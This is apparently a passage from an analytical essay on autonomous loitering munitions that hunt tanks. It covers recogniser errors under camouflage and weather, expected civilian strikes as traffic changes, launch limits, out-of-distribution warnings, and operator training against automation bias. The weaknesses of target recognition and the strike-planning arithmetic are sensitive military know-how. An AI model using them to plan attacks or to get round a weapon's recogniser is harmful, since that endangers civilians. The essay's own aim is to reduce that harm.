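Enemies deliberately change how their tanks look. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, studied detectors trained on 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The detectors did substantially worse when the vehicles were under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. The researchers then used image-editing software to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the detector's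 score, out of 100, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multispectral camouflage.

Developers can use this method only for camouflage they have thought of. Most of the test pictures were also close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to see, so they don't show how well a munition would do from several hundred metres up. Switching to a heat sensor helps against paint and branches, but *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) points out that special coatings can also alter or break up a vehicle's heat signature.

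*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists a vehicle's articulation and configuration among the things that alter its radar picture, so damage that turns or removes a turret can change that picture. A damaged tank that can still fire may stop matching the weapon's target profile, while a burnt-out one may still match. Striking the burnt-out tank again would gain nothing and could kill people salvaging parts from it.

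Weather is easier to study, at least in simulation. Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, created aerial pictures under six kinds of simulated weather, trained a detector for each, and tested the detectors on mixtures of conditions. A commander could use similar results for the tank hunters, checked against real flights, to decide which weather to wait out. Even a large collection of real pictures may leave out some weather conditions. The ATRNet-STAR team, for example, took most of its pictures at night, in light wind and without rain.

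Clutter, decoys and jamming cause different problems. Clutter is anything the sensor picks up besides the target, such as walls, hedges and parked trailers. It can hide a tank or make something else look like one. A decoy is meant to match the target profile, so a weapon that strikes an inflatable tank is working as designed. The harm from that strike depends on where the enemy placed the decoy, and an enemy who wants to waste munitions may be willing to place it beside a farmhouse. Jamming can cut the link the operator needs to stop an attack, or the navigation signals that keep the munitions inside the boundary. The ICRC adds hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and concludes that these dangers make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

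Civilians also move after the scouts have counted them. A car at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a ten-kilometre area in ten minutes, so a count taken half an hour before launch may include none of the cars on the road at launch. The total may still be about right if traffic is steady, but it will be badly wrong if shelling has since started nearby and a whole village is leaving.

### How the number of civilians changes the result

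Assume that the munitions strike 90 per cent of the tanks and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the area, the second figure coming from trials like those described earlier. As before, they scan each vehicle once and there are enough munitions for every match. If *T* is the number of tanks and *C* the number of civilian vehicles, the commander should expect 0.9*T* strikes on tanks and 0.01*C* on civilian vehicles. The false share of the expected strikes is

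0.01*C* ÷ (0.9*T* + 0.01*C*)

With 20 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles present, the weapon is expected to strike 18 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about 1 per cent of its strikes are false. With two tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it is expected to strike 1.8 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles, so about 53 per cent are false. The recogniser's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the mix of vehicles has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, calls this a label shift, meaning that the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same as before.

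If the commander knows where the two tanks are and can draw a smaller boundary that contains them and only ten civilian vehicles, the expected number of strikes is 1.8 on tanks and 0.1 on civilian vehicles, so about 5 per cent of strikes hit civilian vehicles.

Now suppose that local conditions raise the rate for civilian vehicles from 1 to 5 per cent:

| Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected false strikes at 1% | False share at 1% | Expected false strikes at 5% | False share at 5% |
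|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 0.2 | 1% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.8 | 2 | 53% | 10 | 85% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.5 | 22% |

In the small area, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle rises from about 10 per cent to 40 per cent, if the errors are independent. A commander might still be able to justify that attack. In the large area, the munitions would be expected to destroy ten civilian vehicles while hitting fewer than two tanks.

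The same conditions may also make the weapon miss more tanks. If netting cut the share of tanks struck from 90 to 50 per cent, the expected strikes in the small area would be one tank and 0.5 civilian vehicles, so a third of the expected strikes would hit civilian vehicles. The attack would then achieve less and do more harm, and both affect whether it is proportionate.

### What limits can do, and where they fail

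Shrinking the area helped so much because the commander knew where the tanks were. If the commander had instead picked a twentieth of the large area at random, it would contain, on average, 0.1 tanks and ten civilian vehicles. The expected false strikes would fall from 2 to 0.1, but strikes on tanks would fall to 0.09, so 53 per cent of all strikes would still be false. A smaller area always reduces the expected number of false strikes, but it makes each strike more likely to be right only if the commander knows something about where the targets are.

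Where there is traffic, a longer flight also increases the expected number of false strikes. If ten civilian vehicles are in the small area at launch and 30 more enter each hour, munitions that circle for two hours will scan 70. At the 5 per cent rate, the expected number of false strikes is 3.5. Limiting the flight to 20 minutes reduces the number of vehicles scanned to 20 and the expected false strikes to one.

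Limiting the type of target can reduce the error rate. The ICRC gives the example that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the signature of one type of enemy submarine. Civilians fleeing in utility trucks, however, could easily trigger a weapon designed to detect similar trucks that soldiers have taken over.

A cap on the number of strikes limits how many mistakes the weapon can make, but it does not make the weapon more accurate. In the large area at the 5 per cent rate, about 12 vehicles would match. If the commander allowed only two strikes and the munitions met the vehicles in random order, an average of about 1.7 strikes would be on civilian vehicles. The cap would still prevent a third mistake, even if the true error rate were 50 per cent. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the ICRC cites, is a partial precedent. To fall outside that treaty's ban,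 a weapon with several explosive submunitions must contain fewer than ten, and each must be designed to engage a single object.

These limits, which the Geneva draft of December 2025 also listed, can make up for a good deal of ignorance about the algorithm. The number of civilian vehicles struck cannot exceed either the number present or the cap on strikes. If scouts are sure that the only vehicles on a closed military road are enemy tanks, the commander hardly needs to know how the recogniser treats buses. SIPRI and the ICRC take this approach in their joint 2020 report on limits to autonomy. In a passage quoted by Verdict, they explain that controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision "help reduce or at least compensate for the unpredictability" of such weapons.

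But the commander then has to know much more about the place, and the limits have to work. A boundary is unreliable if the enemy can falsify the munitions' navigation signals. A count of vehicles does not include a family sheltering in a barn beside a tank, or a shed that the recogniser mistakes for a tank. Friendly tanks that stray across the boundary will also match the target profile.

In a city, there may be no boundary small enough to exclude civilians. The ICRC stresses that military and civilian objects there are often close together, and that damage to infrastructure can harm people far from the strike. A munition that ruptures a water main, for example, might affect a hospital outside the boundary. The commander could still limit the weapon to one strike, but would need to know what that strike might hit.

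### A sequence of checks before launch

The following sequence puts these considerations in an order that a commander could use:

1. Compare the conditions with those in the test report, including the terrain, season, weather, light, viewing angle, local vehicles and enemy behaviour. Write down every difference and whether anyone has tested its effect.
2. Estimate who and what will be in the area from launch until the last munition has struck or expired. Use a high figure as well as the most likely one.
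3. Set the area, duration, type of target and maximum number of strikes, then recalculate the expected harm.
4. Decide what would stop the attack, who will watch for it and how long a stop would take.
5. Refuse to launch if it is impossible to say what else could trigger a strike, or if the highest plausible harm would be unacceptable.

The order matters because the first two answers determine how tight the limits need to be. A commander who starts with the area headquarters requested will be tempted to find reasons why the conditions are close enough.

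For the two tanks, the test report might cover dry roads in summer, while the attack is planned for a wet autumn evening. Nobody has tested the recogniser in rain. The commander could send up a reconnaissance drone with the same camera and software, but no warhead, and see what it classifies as a tank. If it passes over 60 civilian vehicles without a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate is just under 5 per cent, by the same arithmetic as in the trials, which is a good reason to plan with 5 per cent instead of 1.

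At that rate, with ten civilian vehicles in the small area, the expected number of false strikes is 0.5. If a curfew begins at nine and scouts expect it to leave only two civilian vehicles moving, waiting until then would reduce that number to 0.1. The scouts should check again just before launch. According to the ICRC, attackers must use up-to-date information and keep collecting it until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

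The conditions for stopping should be ones that somebody can observe, such as more than five civilian vehicles inside the boundary, a change from rain to fog, or the loss of the navigation signal. If nobody can watch for them, the designers have to build the stop into the munition, for instance by making it neutralise itself after 20 minutes or when the link fails. The ICRC recalls that a 1907 convention already required submarine contact mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them.

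A commander who refuses to launch the munitions could still attack with a remotely piloted drone, whose crew could look at each vehicle before firing. This may be slower, but the crew would judge one vehicle at a time instead of relying on a forecast about every vehicle in the area.

### Automatic warnings that a scene is unfamiliar

Ideally, the weapon would detect when it was outside its tested conditions, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. The software scores how much each new picture differs from the training data, and above a set score it alerts an operator or holds fire. This check is useful because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence when the input is unfamiliar, as the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains.

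The usual measure of these detectors, called AUROC, is the chance that the software will rate a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. For example, a detector that raises an alarm for 90 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles and 5 per cent of familiar ones would have an AUROC above 0.9. If 4 of the 200 civilian vehicles are unfamiliar, it will raise about 3.6 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones. The thesis recommends a different measure, AUPRC, as more informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

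Whether the false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If the munition holds fire, it will occasionally fail to attack a tank. If it sends a picture to an operator, an operator who has already dismissed nine pictures may pay very little attention to the tenth.

Missed warnings are more dangerous. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes two ways a detector can fail on an unknown object. It may confidently label the object as something it was trained to recognise, or it may not detect the object at all. For the tank hunters, failing to detect a harvester would be harmless, but labelling it as a tank would not. If the warning software relies on the same features as the recogniser, a harvester with a tank-like outline may be labelled as a tank without triggering a warning.

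Shaya tested a related problem by leaving gaps in the training data. The network was trained on pictures of 30 vehicle types at the viewing angle used in the test, but on pictures of ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It named 9 per cent of the test pictures of those ten types correctly, compared with 22.4 per cent when the training data had no pictures of any type at the test angle. It mislabelled 89.5 per cent of them as one of the 30 types. It named about 69 per cent of the pictures of the 30 types correctly, so someone who tested it only on those would not have noticed the problem. The network had no way to answer "unknown", so this was not a test of warning software, but it shows why a weapon's good results on local cars are no evidence of how well it will identify local harvesters.

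Shaya suggests a simpler safeguard. The system always has data on its viewing angle, so it can compare that angle with those in its reference pictures and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An unsupervised munition has no analyst, but it could be programmed not to dive from any angle the testers had not covered. This rule works even when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. But it protects only against differences that somebody has thought to record, and a munition has no instrument for detecting others, such as whether a harvest is under way.

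If the traffic in an area changes from 20 tanks and 20 cars to two tanks and 200 cars, the share of the software's tank identifications that are really cars rises from 1 to 53 per cent. Each car still looks ordinary, so checks on individual pictures would not reveal the change, and a person who knows the local traffic has to notice it.

Software can also try to estimate its own accuracy in a new place without anyone labelling the pictures. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that one family of these methods, which rely on the detector's own outputs, tends to overestimate performance when conditions have shifted. The paper proposes a better method, but it was developed for radar detectors, and someone would have to test it on a recogniser like this one. Until then, a high accuracy estimate from the weapon is not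 a good reason to relax the limits.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes monitoring a drone's model after deployment as a potential way to detect such shifts. Monitoring suits a search-and-rescue drone, which flies repeatedly. A loitering munition may strike before its monitor has processed enough images to detect a change, so monitoring is more useful on the reconnaissance drone that flies first.

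### Acting on uncertain information

Soldiers may object that commanders always act on uncertain information. Scouts miscount, reports arrive late, and an artillery officer never knows exactly who is near the target. If commanders refused to launch an autonomous weapon whenever they were unsure, they might order a barrage instead and kill more people.

The law allows for this by requiring feasible precautions, which the ICRC defines as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Refusal can also cause harm. If the two tanks are shelling a village, waiting for the curfew could kill more civilians than using the munitions would.

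But a commander can manage uncertainty only with some idea of how large it is. Gunners have measured the scatter of their shells, but the commander of the tank hunters may have no comparable figure for the recogniser's errors in this district.

The commander can therefore calculate the expected harm at both ends of the plausible range of error rates and see whether the decision changes. With two tanks and ten civilian vehicles, the weapon would be expected to make 0.1 to 0.5 false strikes, and a commander trying to save a village might launch at either figure. With 200 civilian vehicles, the expected number is 2 to 10, and 10 would probably be too many to justify the attack. More reconnaissance or a smaller area might then be enough to decide. If nobody has tested the weapon in similar conditions and the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, the commander should use another weapon,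 or keep tightening the limits until even the worst rate would be acceptable.

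## Training operators and commanders

Before launch, the commander has to predict what the tank hunters will do with vehicles that do not appear in any test report. During the attack, an operator has to notice when such a prediction is going wrong. Knowing which buttons to press, and in what order, helps little with either task. The operator aboard USS Vincennes could select an aircraft on his console but did not account for how the distance setting worked.

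Training therefore has to change the mental model of the weapon that trainees arrive with. Someone who can tell that a vehicle is a combine harvester will tend to assume that the recogniser can identify it too, and a course that covers only arming, launching and stopping the munitions won't correct that assumption.

### From the camera to the first failure

A sensible programme starts by showing trainees footage from the munition's own camera, taken at its flying height and angle, rather than clear photographs from a brochure. Instructors then explain that the recognition software classifies objects only as "tank" or "not a tank", that it relies mainly on their outlines, and that a person chose the score that counts as a match. Trainees don't need the mathematics of neural networks for this, and a morning may be enough.

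In guided practice, which comes next, trainees watch recorded flights and predict how the recogniser will classify each vehicle before they see its answer. The instructor then changes one thing at a time, such as taking the tarpaulin off a trailer or moving a tractor from stubble to tarmac. A trainee who predicted the first classification correctly for the wrong reason will probably get the second one wrong. The recordings should also include correct classifications. The recogniser classified 68 of the 80 covered trailers in its trial correctly, and a trainee who has seen only the other 12 will expect it to misclassify every covered trailer.

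Instructors should deliberately include system failures in training, because trainees may not see any otherwise. If the recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank, a trainee who watches it classify 50 civilian vehicles has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

### What experiments with planted failures found

Telling people that a machine can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. The best evidence comes from psychologists in Berlin, who had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid warned the students of faults and suggested a diagnosis, which they could check against tank levels and flow rates.

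*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported on 23 students who used a diagnostic aid. All of them were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, half of them also experienced two faults that the aid failed to report. They then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked that fault until the system had reached an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well (22 and 18 per cent overlooked it), presumably because by then everyone had experienced a miss.

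The benefit was narrow, however. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with roughly equal numbers from each group. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory with the reverse result, in which students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

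In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 88 students (*Misuse of automation*). Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis followed the final one (20 per cent), compared with only two of the 44 who had (5 per cent).

For the tank hunters, this means introducing each kind of failure separately. In training on a version that an operator can stop, the screen should label a harvester as a tank in some runs. In others, the warning about unfamiliar scenes should fail to appear, or the link should drop and leave the last picture frozen. Trainees who have only practised catching wrong labels may not suspect a fault when no warning appears or the picture stops changing.

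People can also look at information without absorbing it. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis in the 2010 experiment, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, and most of those five seem not to have taken it in. Instructors could ask trainees to say what they see ("wheels, no gun, trailer behind") before they read the label, which is harder to do without paying attention.

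Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded, more pessimistically, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis still followed a later one. But training that cut the number of people who follow a wrong diagnosis from nine to two would be well worth an afternoon of an operator's time.

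Planted failures can also teach too much distrust. If every fifth label in training is wrong, the trainee may later override a recogniser that is wrong once in a hundred. Instructors should explain the cause of each failure afterwards, so that trainees learn, for example, that the recogniser is unreliable on covered trailers, rather than concluding that it is useless. Later sessions should use realistic error rates, even though long stretches will be dull.

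### Deception, supervised use and refreshers

Once trainees can handle ordinary failures, exercises should make the conditions worse. Instructors can smear mud on the camera window, cut the link or feed the munitions false position data, while an opposing team tries to fool the recogniser with decoys and netting. People who have recently faced such tricks make the best opponents. At Saber Junction, an exercise in Germany in August and September 2026, about a dozen Ukrainian personnel shared lessons on drones and electronic warfare, and a US general said Ukrainians were embedded with his soldiers to advise them (Associated Press' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills in Germany*).

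Supervised use should begin without a warhead. The trainee flies the munition's camera and software over real traffic, predicts what the software will select as a target, then compares the prediction with the log. For the trainee's first real attacks, an experienced operator should be beside them and able to stop the attack.

Refresher training matters because the lesson of one failure fades as the machine goes on working. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that people's trust in an automated car fell after a malfunction and recovered as they drove on without errors. That recovery is appropriate if the malfunction was isolated, but less so if the weakness is still there. In the 2010 Berlin experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked more thoroughly for the whole session, but the session involved only about two hours of work, so it can't show what an operator will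 remember after six months.

A new software version, region or season should therefore trigger a refresher, even if none is scheduled. The refresher can be short. If version 4 has started mistaking lorries with raised tipper bodies for tanks, operators need to see a dozen examples of these lorries but don't need to repeat the whole course.

### Commanders and legal advisers

A commander may never operate the weapon, and the legal adviser almost certainly won't. They need practice in deciding whether to launch, using the documents they would have in a real operation, such as a test report, the conditions from the weapons review and a scouts' count of the traffic.

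Simulation can help operators and commanders learn what an error rate means in practice. At an error rate of 15 per cent, a weapon that encounters 20 covered trailers will mistakenly strike three on average, but a commander may picture exactly three. If the errors are independent and the exercise runs 100 times, about four runs will have no strikes on trailers and about seven will have six or more. A commander who has seen this variation is less likely to assume that the actual number will match the average.

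Legal advisers should practise finding mismatches between a weapon's review and its planned use. One exercise might include a review condition that bans use where civilians operate tracked vehicles, and a scout's photograph of a tracked excavator at the edge of a field. In another, the maintainer could mention in passing that an update arrived yesterday. In some exercises the right answer should be to refuse to launch, because officers who have only practised launching will learn that planning always ends in a launch. Legal advisers and officers should also spend an hour at the operator's station to see how little one person can check.

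The closest published match is a course for leaders that the US Army began piloting at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes it as a three-week course for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants. The first week covers types of autonomous system and ground vehicles, and ends with students planning as a company commander while an instructor plays "a thinking, adaptive enemy". In the second week, students study small drones and their limitations, the radio spectrum, and the effects of terrain and weather, and then plan a defence. The third week covers leadership and ethics and ends with an attack.

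This is a good format because students have to make decisions and then see an opponent exploit them. But the course covers many systems, so a graduate who joins a unit with tank-hunting weapons would still need to study the test results for those weapons' target recogniser.

### General AI education or training on one system

Officers can apply a general education in AI to the next weapon as well. In its 2026 academic year, the US Army's staff college offered a 48-hour elective on AI. Of the 130 students who took it, nearly two-thirds had little or no experience of using AI in operations. An instructor compared it to learning how a rifle works (EIN Presswire's *Beyond the basic rifleman*). However, the course is about large language models and building software agents. Its graduates may ask better questions about a recogniser's training data, but they will not know how a particular weapon's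 recogniser classifies an object such as a harvester.

A little general knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person made ten identifications. They usually received a second opinion, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Each person also received a score for their background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. By the study's statistical estimates, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

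Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The study compared different people and trained no one, so it did not test whether a short course makes officers rely too much on AI. The percentages also count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they include justified reliance as well as over-reliance. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately.

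Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after allowing for age, sex, AI background and practice scores.

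The cadets were harder to mislead than the civilians but hardly any better at accepting good advice from the machine. They rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, compared with 45.1 per cent for the civilians. A training programme therefore has to work on both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice.

Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the cadets three years after the civilians. A background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for academy attendance. The cadets' AI classes may have mattered less than the academy's selection or its general military training.

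For someone about to use the tank hunters, training on that weapon should come first. It costs more over time than general education, because instructors have to revise it with every significant update to the weapon, but it teaches users to predict what the weapon will do. General education makes more sense earlier in a career, before officers know which weapons they will command.

### What civilians can show about soldiers

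The percentages for the Berlin students don't transfer to soldiers. The students sat in a quiet laboratory, with no lives at stake and nobody outranking them. Soldiers may be more careful because their mistakes can kill people, or less careful because they are exhausted and a senior officer wants a result. The groups were also small, so a figure such as 80 per cent represents only about eight people.

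The direction of the effect is more likely to transfer, because it depends on how people divide their attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners. The West Point study is closer to the military, but its participants were students who had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and received bonus marks for taking part. An armed force could settle the matter at little expense by planting failures in its own exercises and comparing crews who had met such failures in training with crews who had only been warned about them.

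### Simulators, live practice and who should attend

Simulators are cheap and safe, and instructors can repeat the same failure for every trainee. *Fort Benning integrates virtual drone training into OSUT program of instruction* (Snyder, 2026) describes a 10-hour drone course in which new infantry soldiers practise on flight simulators. But like all simulations, these leave out some real conditions, and trainees know that nothing they do in them will hurt anyone.

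Live practice exposes operators to wind, dust and failing batteries. A one-week course at Fort Benning provides 22 hours of live flying as well as simulation. It keeps soldiers at the base for up to two extra weeks, and they still have to certify on their own unit's drones afterwards (U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones*). An advanced course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, has increased its live engagements, in which students fly small drones armed with plastic explosive at a target, from 5 to 12 (DVIDS's *Fort Rucker's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course Ramps Up Tactical Drone Training*). Each engagement uses explosives, range time and probably a drone.

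Much of this training teaches people to fly a drone and aim it themselves. Good pilots will understand radio links and weather, but flying teaches them little about what target-recognition software will match. For the tank hunters, most practice with failures could take place in a simulator. Live hours would be better spent on unarmed flights over real traffic than on setting off more explosives.

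Armed forces also have to decide whether to train a few specialists or every user, and the US Army is doing some of both. Its special operations school graduated the first class of a course for "robotics and technology integrators" in May 2026 (Wasickanin (2026), in *Forging Overmatch*). Soldiers in a new Army job, reported in October, will advise commanders on using autonomous systems (Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). The Special Forces' training chief believes that drone pilots and mechanics are no longer enough (Tucker (2026), in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*).

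Specialists can keep up with every software version, and training them takes less time overall. Sending ten people on a three-week course takes about 1,200 working hours, while giving 600 soldiers 22 hours each takes 13,200. But a specialist may be asleep, wounded or with another company when the attack begins. Commanders may also start to defer to the specialist, although the decision to attack remains the commander's.

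The Pennsylvania National Guard opens its 10-day drone course to soldiers from every specialty because, the course's manager argues, any soldier could have to operate a drone (Bedwell, 2026, in *Drones up*). That argument is persuasive for reconnaissance drones. For a weapon that selects its own targets, it would be safer to let only people who have trained on it launch it, and to have specialists keep their training current.

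Nobody yet seems to know how long such courses should be. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* sets up six pilot courses and eight certifications, partly to find out which methods, prerequisites and course lengths work best. The Marine Corps Training and Education Command has seven regional hubs to run the courses and a central one in Quantico, Virginia, to collect the lessons. This arrangement is sensible as long as the lessons cover weapon errors as well as trainee errors.

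### How training goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to show only successful demonstrations, because nobody wants the weapon to fail in front of a general. If the munitions find 90 per cent of tanks, they will find ten out of ten about 35 per cent of the time. A demonstration without failures is therefore weak evidence that they find tanks reliably, and if there are no tractors on the range, it gives no evidence of how the munitions respond to tractors. It may also give the audience a false impression that later training has to correct. But the evidence that repeated success makes people careless is mixed. In the 2010 Berlin experiment, students' trust in the aid rose while it kept working, but those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than those who had seen five.

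Skills also decay when people don't use them, and automation gives people fewer chances to use them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had used the most automated aid in the study had trouble returning to manual work. An operator may go a year without having to stop a munition, and then have a few seconds to do it. To find out how often to repeat the training, armed forces can plant a failure in routine exercises one, three and six months after the course and note when people begin to miss it.

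Staff turnover has a similar effect on the unit as a whole. If 12 people complete the course and a third of those remaining leave each year, eight are left after one year and about five after two. Those who leave take what they learned about local harvesters with them unless somebody has written it down. Each unit should keep its own log of the weapon's mistakes, and new arrivals should read it before they launch the weapon.

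Vendors usually have to write part of the manual because they know the design best. But they want to sell the weapon, and they have not seen the district where it will be used. Manuals also go out of date quickly. The US Army has been adapting its target-recognition software for drones with an operational unit and refining it using soldiers' feedback (ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*). This should make the software more useful, but each refinement may change the behaviour that the last manual described. The independent testers should therefore write the part on failures and update it for each version.

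### One operator and many munitions

Some critics would say that no training can prepare one person to supervise many fast weapons. Suppose excellent training cuts the time the operator needs to check a vehicle from 12 seconds to six. If ten munitions each select a vehicle within half a minute, the operator can then check five of the vehicles instead of two. But if the commander launches 20 munitions next time, 15 will strike vehicles that the operator has not checked.

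Research on attention supports the critics. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. When someone supervises 20 munitions, each one competes with the other 19 for attention. Applying these findings to armed swarms is an inference, because they come from other kinds of automation, but weapons are unlikely to be easier to supervise.

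The objection holds for checking individual strikes, but it is much weaker against training for decisions made before launch, when the commander may have hours to choose the area, time and number of munitions. Operators can also rehearse the command that stops the whole group, so that they send it as soon as an agreed sign appears.

Even a trained operator can stop an attack only so quickly, and trainees should measure how long they take. If ten munitions strike over 30 seconds, one hits every three seconds. If the operator takes nine seconds to recognise the first mistaken strike and send the stop command, about three more munitions will have struck by then, and any that can't break off a dive will follow. The commander should include those strikes in the expected harm before launching. If that makes the harm unacceptable, the commander has to slow the attack down, because more training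 will not make the operator fast enough.

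## Testing whether people understand the weapon

After a training course, the unit still has to find out who can predict what the tank hunters will do. A certificate shows only that a soldier attended and perhaps could repeat the content on the last day. The British board of inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fully trained, yet the crew took a symbol to mean a missile when the criteria for displaying it were very broad.

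### Why confidence and trust are poor measures

Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much in testing whether they understand the weapon. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees watched films of a stranger near a colleague, decided whether to shoot, and then said whether they felt they had decided correctly. Their confidence stayed very high even when they were wrong. The 54 who saw clear films made the right decision 77.6 per cent of the time. The other 27, who saw darkened, blurred films, were right 69.4 per cent of the time but more confident.

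Trust questionnaires measure attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions and found that international oversight increased their trust. Oversight is a reasonable ground for trust, but knowing about it would not help an officer predict what a munition will do when it detects a harvester.

The West Point experiment provides a more direct comparison. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, but the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Neither trust nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice.

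### Predicting what the weapon will do

A better test is to ask people to predict the weapon's behaviour, as they do in guided practice, but on recorded flights they have never seen. The trainee says whether the munition would strike each vehicle and how likely that prediction is to be right, and the examiner checks the answer against the software's log. The correct answer is what the weapon did, even if that was a mistake, so a trainee who predicts a strike on a covered trailer is right if the recogniser classified the trailer as a tank.

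Some recordings should show kinds of vehicle that the course left out, because a trainee who has only memorised examples will have to guess at those. Commanders need a version of the test that covers a whole attack. They could predict how many civilian vehicles the munitions will strike, giving a range they expect to be right nine times out of ten. If the result falls outside that range in five exercises out of ten, the commander is much too confident.

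### Scoring the predictions

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such predictions, for use with weather forecasts. The examiner counts each outcome as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, then subtracts the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

Suppose an operator is 90 per cent confident in each of 20 predictions and gets 14 right. The difference is 0.1 for each right prediction and 0.9 for each wrong one, so the score is

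(14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.25

Someone who always says 50 per cent also scores 0.25, whatever happens, because the difference is always 0.5. An operator who says 70 per cent each time and gets 14 right scores

(14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) ÷ 20 = 0.21

The operator who said 90 per cent and the one who said 70 per cent were both right 70 per cent of the time, but only the second was well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matched how often the predictions proved right. If someone states the same probability *p* every time and is right a share *r* of the time, their score is (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). Overconfidence added 0.04 to the first operator's score, and the remaining 0.21 came from not knowing which predictions were doubtful.

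A fourth operator could reduce that part too:

| Stated confidence | Predictions right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |
| 50% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.21 |
| 90% on ten, 50% on the other ten | 9 of the first ten, 5 of the rest | 0.17 |

The last operator is the most useful to a commander, because the 50 per cent predictions identify the vehicles that scouts should look for and the munitions should avoid.

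Twenty predictions are enough to expose serious overconfidence. If the first operator were right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of getting 14 or fewer right would be about 1 per cent. But 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 88 per cent, so the third operator's good calibration could be partly luck.

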